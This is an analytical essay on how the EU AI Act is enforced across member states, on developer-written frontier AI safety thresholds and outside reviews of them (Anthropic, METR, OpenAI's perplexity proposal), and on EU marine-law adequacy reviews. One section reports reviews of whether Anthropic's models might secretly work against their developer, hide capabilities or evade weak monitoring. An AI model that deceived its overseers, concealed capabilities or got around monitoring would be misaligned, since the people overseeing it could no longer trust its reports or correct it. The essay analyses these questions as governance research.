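Article 70 of the Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. It sets no headcount, and governments report their authorities' resources to the Commission. A regulator with two AI specialists and one with fifty could therefore both claim to be adequately staffed.

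Staffing affects what an authority can find. An authority may demand a high-risk system's source code if the provider's documents and data are not enough to establish whether the system complies, but CMS doubts that most of the 2,000 bodies could understand the code. An inspector who cannot run a test has to rely on the provider's own results.

Small authorities can get help from a scientific panel that national authorities may consult. The Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to the panel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The country may have to pay for the advice, and the 2026 amendment ties the fee to what the Commission itself pays.

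Article 99 sets maximum fines but no minimum. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking a ban, and €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk duties. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small firms, which face the lower one. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for selling an inaccurate melanoma detector. Authorities must weigh factors such as the gravity of the harm and the size of the company, but one country could still fine this provider €50,000 and another €50 million.

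Governments also decide whether their own public bodies can be fined. If a country exempts them, a welfare office that uses a biased system to screen claims faces no fine, although a bank that did something similar would. Legislators deliberately let governments set this rule for themselves. In some legal systems, courts rather than regulators impose the fines.

### Sandboxes

A company uses a sandbox for a limited time and follows a plan agreed with the supervising authority. Every country must offer at least one, alone or jointly with others. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the deadline for this to 2 August 2027. Lithuania has already launched pilots.

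Sandboxes may matter more for consistency than their size suggests, because the authority running one has to decide what a general duty means for a particular product. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines for what it does in the sandbox. It also receives a report that market surveillance authorities and notified bodies should take "positively into account". Suppose a Lithuanian sandbox accepts 85% accuracy on difficult moles. The developer will bring that figure to its assessor, and a later applicant in Lithuania will probably be given the same one. If a Spanish sandbox settled on 95%, it would start a different practice there, without either country passing a law.

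The amendment is meant to limit this. It widens the Commission's power to set common rules for how sandboxes work, including their governance, and lets the Commission's AI Office run a sandbox at EU level.

The amendment now lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in cars, aircraft and some other products. These products have their own safety laws, and the AI Act applies to them only in small part. A country that allows these tests must write a framework for them and notify the Commission of it before using it. A carmaker could therefore be allowed to run a trial in one country but have no legal way to run it in a neighbouring one.

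### Live facial recognition

On this subject the Act openly allows the rules themselves to differ. Article 5 bans police from using live remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist, in publicly accessible places. It makes exceptions for three purposes:

- a targeted search for particular victims, such as abducted or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
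- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass a national law, which may allow all or only some of them and may be stricter than the Act. Police could therefore be allowed to use a camera network to search for a kidnapped child in one country but not in a neighbouring one. Each use also requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without it but must request it within 24 hours.

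In 2025 Hungary passed a law that allows facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that 31 organisations singled out this law in an open letter, and adds that legal experts consider the use a violation of the Act. Attending a banned march is a petty offence and is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. But the Act's ban covers only live identification. If police matched photographs days after a march, the search would fall under the conditions for high-risk systems, which do not apply before December 2027. The lawfulness of the Hungarian system may therefore depend partly on how quickly police compare the faces, which the police themselves control.

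This is the clearest sign so far that a government may interpret the Act's substance in its own way. It is a single case about a ban, and it indicates little about how countries will judge accuracy or human oversight.

### Notified bodies and the lesson of the breast implants

A notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU, whichever country authorised the body. If one country's notifying authority is careless, a body it authorised can let a poor product into all 27 markets. Manufacturers can also shop around for the most lenient one. The EU has long experienced both problems with medical devices, which have relied on notified bodies since the 1990s.

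The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide and filled many of the implants with a cheaper silicone gel than its approved design specified. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced each visit in advance, so the company could hide the cheap gel before the inspectors came. French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

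In *Schmitt* (2017), a case about what a notified body owed patients, the Court of Justice held that the body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But it had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

A 2012 investigation tested whether assessors would knowingly approve a bad design, which the PIP fraud does not show because it began with the manufacturer. Reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a manufacturer selling a fictitious all-metal hip implant, whose file indicated that it would release dangerous amounts of metal into patients' bodies. Some of the notified bodies they approached were willing to approve it. The reporters did not choose notified bodies at random, so their findings don't show how common such assessors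 were, but approval from one would have been enough to sell the implant across the EU.

The Commission responded in 2013 with joint assessments. Before a country authorises or renews a notified body for medical devices, experts from the Commission and other member states examine it together with the national authority. The number of these bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years, although some may have left for commercial reasons. The 2017 medical device regulation made joint assessments permanent and required unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years.

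The stricter regime also created a shortage of notified bodies. They all had to apply again under the 2017 regulation, and only about 20 had been approved when it took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers had to wait for certificates, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadline for obtaining them by several years.

How strictly an AI assessor is checked depends partly on the route it takes to approval. The original Act does not itself provide for joint assessment by several countries. A national authority examines the applicant and notifies the Commission and the other countries, which can object. The 2026 amendment adds a single application and a unified procedure for bodies that also work under product laws, where those laws provide for one, as the medical-device regulation does. An assessor of melanoma detectors could face experts from several countries, while one applying only to assess facial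 recognition might face only its national authority.

The amendment introduces a common list of codes for what each body is competent to assess, to make authorisations comparable. The codes describe the type of product or biometric system and the underlying AI technology. They should prevent a body that specialises in lifts from certifying a neural network that reads X-rays, but they don't show how strict a body is.

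Existing notified bodies may also assess AI in the products they cover, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties start for those products. Bodies without AI authorisation by then will have to stop assessing AI just as demand peaks. Countries that still lack a notifying authority can't authorise any bodies, so their companies will have to use bodies in other countries.

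A fraud like PIP's could also happen with software. A provider could show an assessor one version of a melanoma detector and sell another, or tune the detector to the test set. The Act requires notified bodies to run their own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy them, which TÜV Rheinland did not do with PIP. But each body decides for itself when the provider's tests are good enough.

### What pulls practice together

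The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative per member state, is the main forum for national authorities. It advises and coordinates, and one of its subgroups brings the market surveillance authorities together. At the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, countries compared experiences of sandboxes, market surveillance and banned practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Board also adopted rules for an elected chair with a two-year term.

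Discussion in the Board can align national authorities' practice, but the Board cannot overrule them. Marcelin compares this with EU data protection law, where a "one-stop shop" requires authorities to cooperate on cross-border cases. The European Data Protection Board can also settle disputes between them with binding decisions. The AI Act has no equally strong mechanism for ordinary high-risk systems, although authorities can run joint investigations, and the Commission can review a national measure against a product if another country objects.

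The Commission's guidelines on banned practices and on the definition of an AI system also help consistency, because they give every inspector the same examples to work from. An authority that departs from them will have to explain why if a company challenges it in court.

Moving cases from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office does the most to make the Act's application consistent. The Office already had sole charge of general-purpose models, and under the original Act it also supervised AI systems whose provider had built the underlying model. The 2026 amendment makes it the sole supervisor of those systems and extends this authority to cases where one company in a group builds the model and another sells the system. The Office also takes over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It will supervise other companies in the same group that use such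 a system, while outside users, such as a hospital or an employer, remain under national supervision. There are exceptions, especially in sectors with their own supervisors.

The AI Office has gained powers similar to those of the EU's competition enforcers. It can carry out inspections, make a company's commitments binding and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission will also handle pre-sale assessments for systems under the AI Office that need an outside check. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on such a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, explain why.

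If a large AI company sells a chatbot built on its own model, one enforcer will interpret the rules for the whole EU. A small Irish firm that builds a recruitment tool on the same model will answer to the Irish authorities, and a German competitor will answer to the German ones. National differences will therefore mostly affect smaller providers and the organisations that use AI, which are the least able to afford legal advice in 27 countries.

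Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring their products after sale, and the original Act required the Commission to prescribe a common template for it. For the sake of flexibility, the amendment also replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers may therefore write their plans in their own way, and national inspectors will have to judge whether plans in different formats are good enough.

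## What happens when developers write their own safety thresholds?

The EU, California and New York let the developers of the most capable AI models decide what counts as dangerous. They expect each developer to have a frontier safety framework, a document that sets the capability levels at which the developer will require stronger safeguards. Large banks have a similar freedom when they use their own models to calculate how much risk they carry.

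A typical threshold describes something a model can do. A company might write that once a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, it will release the model only with filters that block such requests. The company's own staff then test the model, judge whether it has reached that level and decide whether the filters are good enough.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act identifies general-purpose models "with systemic risk" mainly by the computation used to train them. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but the Act doesn't say how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills part of this gap. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led its drafting. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. Unlike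 a harmonised standard, it gives no presumption of conformity.

A company that signs the chapter must address at least four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may release the model only if every risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET defends this arrangement, arguing that a company must set its tiers in advance and so cannot loosen them just before a release.

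Developers have wide latitude in writing their own thresholds. In 2025, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a template framework with sample wording for "unacceptable" tiers. It told developers they could adapt the wording because the code does not prescribe any.

The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's full framework and, before a model goes on the market, a report on that model's risks. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must redo the risk assessment at least every twelve months. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office can object, and the Commission can back the objection with its enforcement powers. Companies that build on a model may complain to the AI Office, and the scientific panel may send it a formal alert.

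California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer decides which capabilities are warning signs of such an incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) sees the law's aim as making companies more open about how they define and assess their thresholds.

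California's bill requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to a summary by the news site CalMatters. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models that they use internally. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, and no official approves their thresholds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that ignores its own framework, but a developer that publishes a lax threshold and keeps to it seems to comply. The bill also strengthens protections for whistleblowers, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

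California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York largely followed that blueprint in its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, large developers must also state in their public reports the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments.

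Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act had stronger checks, requiring third-party audits and protecting whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act does neither, though it keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the state's financial regulator will share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can also write rules and might require more detail about thresholds, which would give New York more say over them than California has.

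Once a framework is legally enforceable, its author has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has both a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, called the second document weaker and said it contains no binding commitments on how the company uses models internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a long reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and reads it as arguing that the second framework provides necessary flexibility.

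### How companies word the same threshold

Three frameworks published in 2025 defined dangerous help with biological weapons in different ways.

| Framework | Who gets the help | What the help achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deploying it |
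| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using tools from 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios |

Suppose a model can guide a student through making a toxin but can't help spread it. The model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, while Anthropic could argue that its wording requires help with both making and spreading the toxin. Google would have to estimate how much extra harm to expect, which depends on the scenarios it has chosen.

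OpenAI's 2021 baseline matters because a company that instead compares each new model with those already on the market may find that each adds only a little, even if the total help since 2021 is large. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, praises the company for giving both the absolute risk and the risk its models add to what others already offer.

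Google set a numerical threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's report that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had made material progress towards this threshold. The model had not reached it but had triggered an early-warning alert, which Google sets lower so that it has time to act. METR's template instead describes a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously. A model that cut the cost of high-impact attacks tenfold but still needed human hackers would cross Google's threshold and could stay below the one in the template.

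The companies differ most visibly on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year in "effective training compute", which combines more hardware with more efficient methods. That equals two years of growth at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024, which Anthropic estimated at 35-fold a year. OpenAI's 2025 framework had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it helped every researcher as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer would as an assistant. One way to reach the higher level was to develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

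A company that doubled its rate of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining well below OpenAI's. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured progress in computation and OpenAI measured it in weeks.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from practices no company had written down.

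Almost all of the frameworks lacked a numerical risk tolerance, meaning how likely a catastrophe may be before the company considers the risk too high. Few specified the capability level at which the company would pause development. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can hardly judge whether "significant help" to a novice is a strict threshold or a lax one. However, the scores rate only the written frameworks, and a company with a poor framework might still test its models carefully. Some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored.

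### Anthropic and the factor of two

In 2026 Anthropic came close to its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR, an outside organization that read unpublished versions of Anthropic's risk reports, followed the company's progress toward the threshold.

METR's May 2026 review found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought the results were weak evidence about overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job.

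Anthropic then changed the definition. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz describes the change as a move from simple statements to more specific ones. Specific thresholds are easier to check, but a company that rewrites a threshold shortly before reaching it invites suspicion, even if the new wording is better.

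In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

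The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of research to two decimal places. A reader who saw only "not yet" would also not have known how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, as Anthropic had said, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

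On the same day, 5 November, METR published a longer study of the speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

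That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and that most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. But in informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures can be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it.

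The choice of baseline can also decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, and that progress ran at one unit a year until 2024, 1.5 units a year for the next two years, and 2.4 units a year now. Research is 2.4 times as fast as in the earlier period, which crosses the threshold, but only 1.6 times as fast as in the later one, which does not.

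On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows either basis. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written, after reading the study and the policy, that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The timing does not prove that METR's study changed Anthropic's mind. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had said on 5 November that the company's own analysis would follow within weeks.

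The company's obligations after crossing the threshold are less clear. Calvin says the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that the risk was under control. If so, the threshold serves mainly as a warning, and the company decides how to respond.

### Agreement on low risk, without adequate proof

METR separately examined whether Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. The August report argues in eight claims that the risk is low. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment (goals that conflict with what the developer intended) is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known problems. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

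Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

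This distinction matters for thresholds. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that argument won't apply to a later model that is capable enough. A regulator that asked only whether the risk was low would have recorded agreement between the company and its reviewer and missed the warning about the next report.

### What reviewers may see and publish

Anthropic gave METR access on different terms for each piece of work.

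| Work | Access | Anthropic's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| Study of research speed-up, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact anything not already public; redacted most of the key evidence |
| Employee-like access, announced October 2026 | Internal systems, company hardware and office space | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |

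Nothing was redacted from the review with the worst terms, while the one with far more data lost most of its best evidence. This is probably because a short critique of a document contains few secrets, whereas a study of what makes research faster contains many. The number of redactions would therefore be a poor measure of how freely a reviewer worked. METR also made minor wording changes and improved its methodology after feedback from Anthropic on the October review, but no conclusion changed.

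METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) began as a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted some of the material, but METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe in a table which important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing a roadmap for faster research would increase the risk METR was worried about.

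That argument is serious because a detailed account of what works would be useful to every competitor. But the public has to accept the doubling largely on trust, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than they ideally should. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full report without publishing it. Mowshowitz relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company.

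The newest arrangement gives METR the most access, and other evaluators start with less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and that they should not hold equity in it. Six METR employees have employee-level access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. SecureBio, for example, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

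Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worried about companies choosing their own reviewers. Even a developer with no veto over individual reports could decline to renew a harsh evaluator's access.

Reviewers can also assess the same risk at several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted, METR's conclusions did not depend on redacted information. Participation in the pilot was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have stayed out.

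### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on common limits instead of each writing its own thresholds. The limits would cap how far AI may exceed human ability and would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

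Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose these probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three words in a row. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

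A perplexity threshold is appealing after the dispute over Anthropic's factor of two. Any laboratory can calculate perplexity, nobody has to decide what "significant help" means, and the number changes smoothly, so a limit can be set well before a model becomes dangerous. Perplexity is also plausibly linked to capability, because predicting the next line of a proof or program requires some of the ability to write it.

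Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, often after it has learned to predict text. It can make a model much better at hacking or chemistry without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Under a limit on perplexity alone, a company could stop improving its text prediction just short of the limit and use its computers for reinforcement learning.

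The choice of text matters too. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) measures how well its base models predict the company's own code, which no competitor can test on. If each laboratory chose its own text, the figures would have the same weakness as the three countries' test sets for mole photographs. A shared text would solve that problem only if it stayed secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. A company might even want its model to score poorly, to stay under the limit.

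Different measures can also give different estimates of the speed of progress. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used OpenAI's data to calculate that prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous four years. Benchmarks at Anthropic suggested that progress had sped up by a factor of about two. Both figures may be correct, since they come from different companies and different measures, but a rule that triggers "when progress doubles" could give opposite results depending on which measure it uses.

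Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to using perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity could still be useful as one signal among several, because a sharp fall in the perplexity of a laboratory's models would give outsiders a reason to ask for other tests.

### Should developers write the thresholds?

The best argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they know the most. They can test a model months before anyone outside sees it, and testing methods change too fast for a statute to keep up. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A legislator who wrote a numerical threshold into law today would be guessing, and companies would then have to optimise for that number.

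Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that safeguards are workable and its competitors have to follow. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, other leading companies followed with their own, and the laws in California and New York now require a kind of document that companies invented. Amodei also points to costly decisions, such as withholding a class of models from general release between February and June 2026 while Anthropic strengthened its defences against cyberattacks.

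A company that sets its own thresholds can also rewrite its promises when they become hard to keep. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its next risk level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests, which the policy left out. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, and it had published a marked-up version showing it, but it did not need any outsider's approval.

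The laws only partly fix this. The EU code makes companies set their tiers before they test, and California requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days. Under both, a company can choose a looser definition for its next model.

Newman and colleagues argue that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", and that government, academia and civil society should determine and oversee the thresholds. They compare AI with other industries where mistakes can be irreversible. The comparison is fair with regard to responsibility, but regulators in those industries usually have decades of accident data, while AI regulators have almost none. If a government took over drafting the thresholds tomorrow, it would probably hire the same experts and start from the companies' documents.

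Cotra complains that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, which leaves auditors little to check. This suggests a more modest division of work. Legislators could let developers choose their own safeguards but require them all to answer the same questions in the same form: who receives the model's help, which year's tools that help is compared with, over what period, and how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company stopped. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would then have come with a baseline, a measure and a margin of error.

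## How does an adequacy review find a weak definition?

EU marine law offers the fullest example of an adequacy review, in which an outside body judges implementers' written definitions against the law's goal. A 2008 directive required countries to bring their seas to "good environmental status" by 2020, and Article 3 describes such seas as "clean, healthy and productive". Those words are too general to test a water sample against, so Article 9 had each coastal country define good status for its own waters. Article 12 required the European Commission to assess those definitions.

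The directive covers eleven topics, including biodiversity, commercial fish, invasive species, litter and underwater noise, in a sentence or two each. For litter, the standard is that its properties and quantities cause no harm to the coastal and marine environment. In 2010 the Commission added criteria and indicators, but countries still had to work out how much litter was harmful and where to count it. By July 2012 each country had to assess the current state of its seas, define good status, and set targets for reaching it.

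### The reviewers' questions

The European Commission's *The first phase of implementation of the Marine Strategy Framework Directive (2008/56/EC)* (2014) lists the principles behind the review. Put as questions, they are:

- Does the definition cover every topic and all of the country's waters?
- Is it specific and quantified, so that someone can measure progress towards it?
- Does it fit the definitions of other countries on the same sea?
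- Does the assessment of the current state use the available science and give a baseline for later comparison?
- Do the targets follow from that assessment and from the definition, and could the country realistically reach good status by 2020?
- Does the country use the limits that already exist in EU law or, where there are none, in the international conventions that protect each sea?

A country that satisfied every principle, even minimally, earned the grade "adequate". Failing one or more led to "partially adequate" or "inadequate".

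The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2014), which contains the detailed results, also graded "consistency" and "coherence". Consistency there means that one country's papers fit together, so that its targets follow from its definition. Coherence means agreement between countries, which discussions of the AI Act usually call "consistency", so the terms can mislead. The directive uses "consistent" more loosely. It calls for "consistent" assessment methods across a shared sea, and it also has the Commission judge whether a country's papers are "consistent with" the directive.

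Outside consultants read each country's papers closely for gaps, then filled in a questionnaire for each topic. Commission staff turned the results into a short sheet on each country, with strong points, weak points and recommendations.

### How a fish definition got its grade

The grading is easiest to follow for fish, because fisheries scientists had already agreed on reference levels. The reviewers expected a country to commit to fishing every scientifically assessed stock at or below the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that fishers can take year after year without running the stock down. They also expected the total weight of breeding fish to stay above a recognised level. The definition had to cover the age and size of the fish as well, since a stock made up mostly of young fish may be in trouble even if there are plenty of them.

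| Country | Notable feature of its definition | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Finland | Sustainable-yield limit for all fish and shellfish | Adequate |
| Sweden | The same limit, but only for fish | Partially adequate |
| Spain, France | Sustainable yield as a target, not as a limit for good status | Inadequate |
| Estonia | No requirement that stocks stay within safe biological limits | Inadequate |
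| Romania | Good status defined for a single stock | Inadequate |

Each grade rested on several criteria, so the feature in the table may not be the only reason for it. Estonia's case is still striking because the country was supposed to add detail to the directive but asked for less than the directive did. The directive calls for all commercial fish stocks to be within safe biological limits.

Spain and France made a subtler change by treating sustainable yield as a target instead of a limit. Under a limit, a sea is not in good status until fishing falls to that level, whereas a target leaves the meaning of good status open. The two countries also differed from the others on breeding stock, requiring only a 50% probability that it was above the reference level, which accepts an even chance that a stock is too small.

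Reviewers have to read definitions and targets together because a country can do well on one and poorly on the other. Germany's definition was adequate but its targets were not, apparently because it was unclear whether they applied to every fish stock. The Dutch definition was inadequate, but the Dutch targets were adequate and included a clear limit on fishing.

The line between "partially adequate" and "inadequate" is harder to reconstruct. Ireland and the Netherlands both defined good status for fish only in general terms, and both implied the same precautionary level for breeding stock. Yet the Commission rated Ireland's definition partially adequate and the Dutch one inadequate. The summary does not explain the difference, though the separate technical reports on each country may. The Commission conceded that "partially adequate" covered a broad range of quality.

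### What the reviewers found in 2014

The reviewers could grade 20 of the 23 coastal countries. For three of the topics, the definitions scored as follows.

| Topic | Adequate | Partially adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Invasive species | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Commercial fish | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Only three of these sixty grades were "adequate". Across all topics, and counting the initial assessments and targets as well, the two best countries scored 60 to 70% of the maximum. All the others scored below 55%, and the lowest scored 9%.

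The European Commission counted more than 20 different determinations of good status, or roughly one per country. Some variety was to be expected because the seas differ, but even among neighbours on the same sea, agreement was moderate to low. It was highest in the north-east Atlantic and lowest in the Mediterranean and the Black Sea.

Most countries' definitions barely went beyond the directive's wording. Many were not measurable, and some countries took a "pick and choose" approach to existing limits. For example, EU water law already had a list of priority pollutants, but countries selected different substances from it. The Commission expected the seas to improve only modestly if countries kept these definitions.

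The European Commission's staff document describes several ways a definition can look complete but settle very little. The simplest was to copy the law, as Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal did when they repeated the directive's sentence on invasive species word for word. Their definitions matched but added nothing to the directive, so a reviewer who checked only for agreement between countries would have missed the problem.

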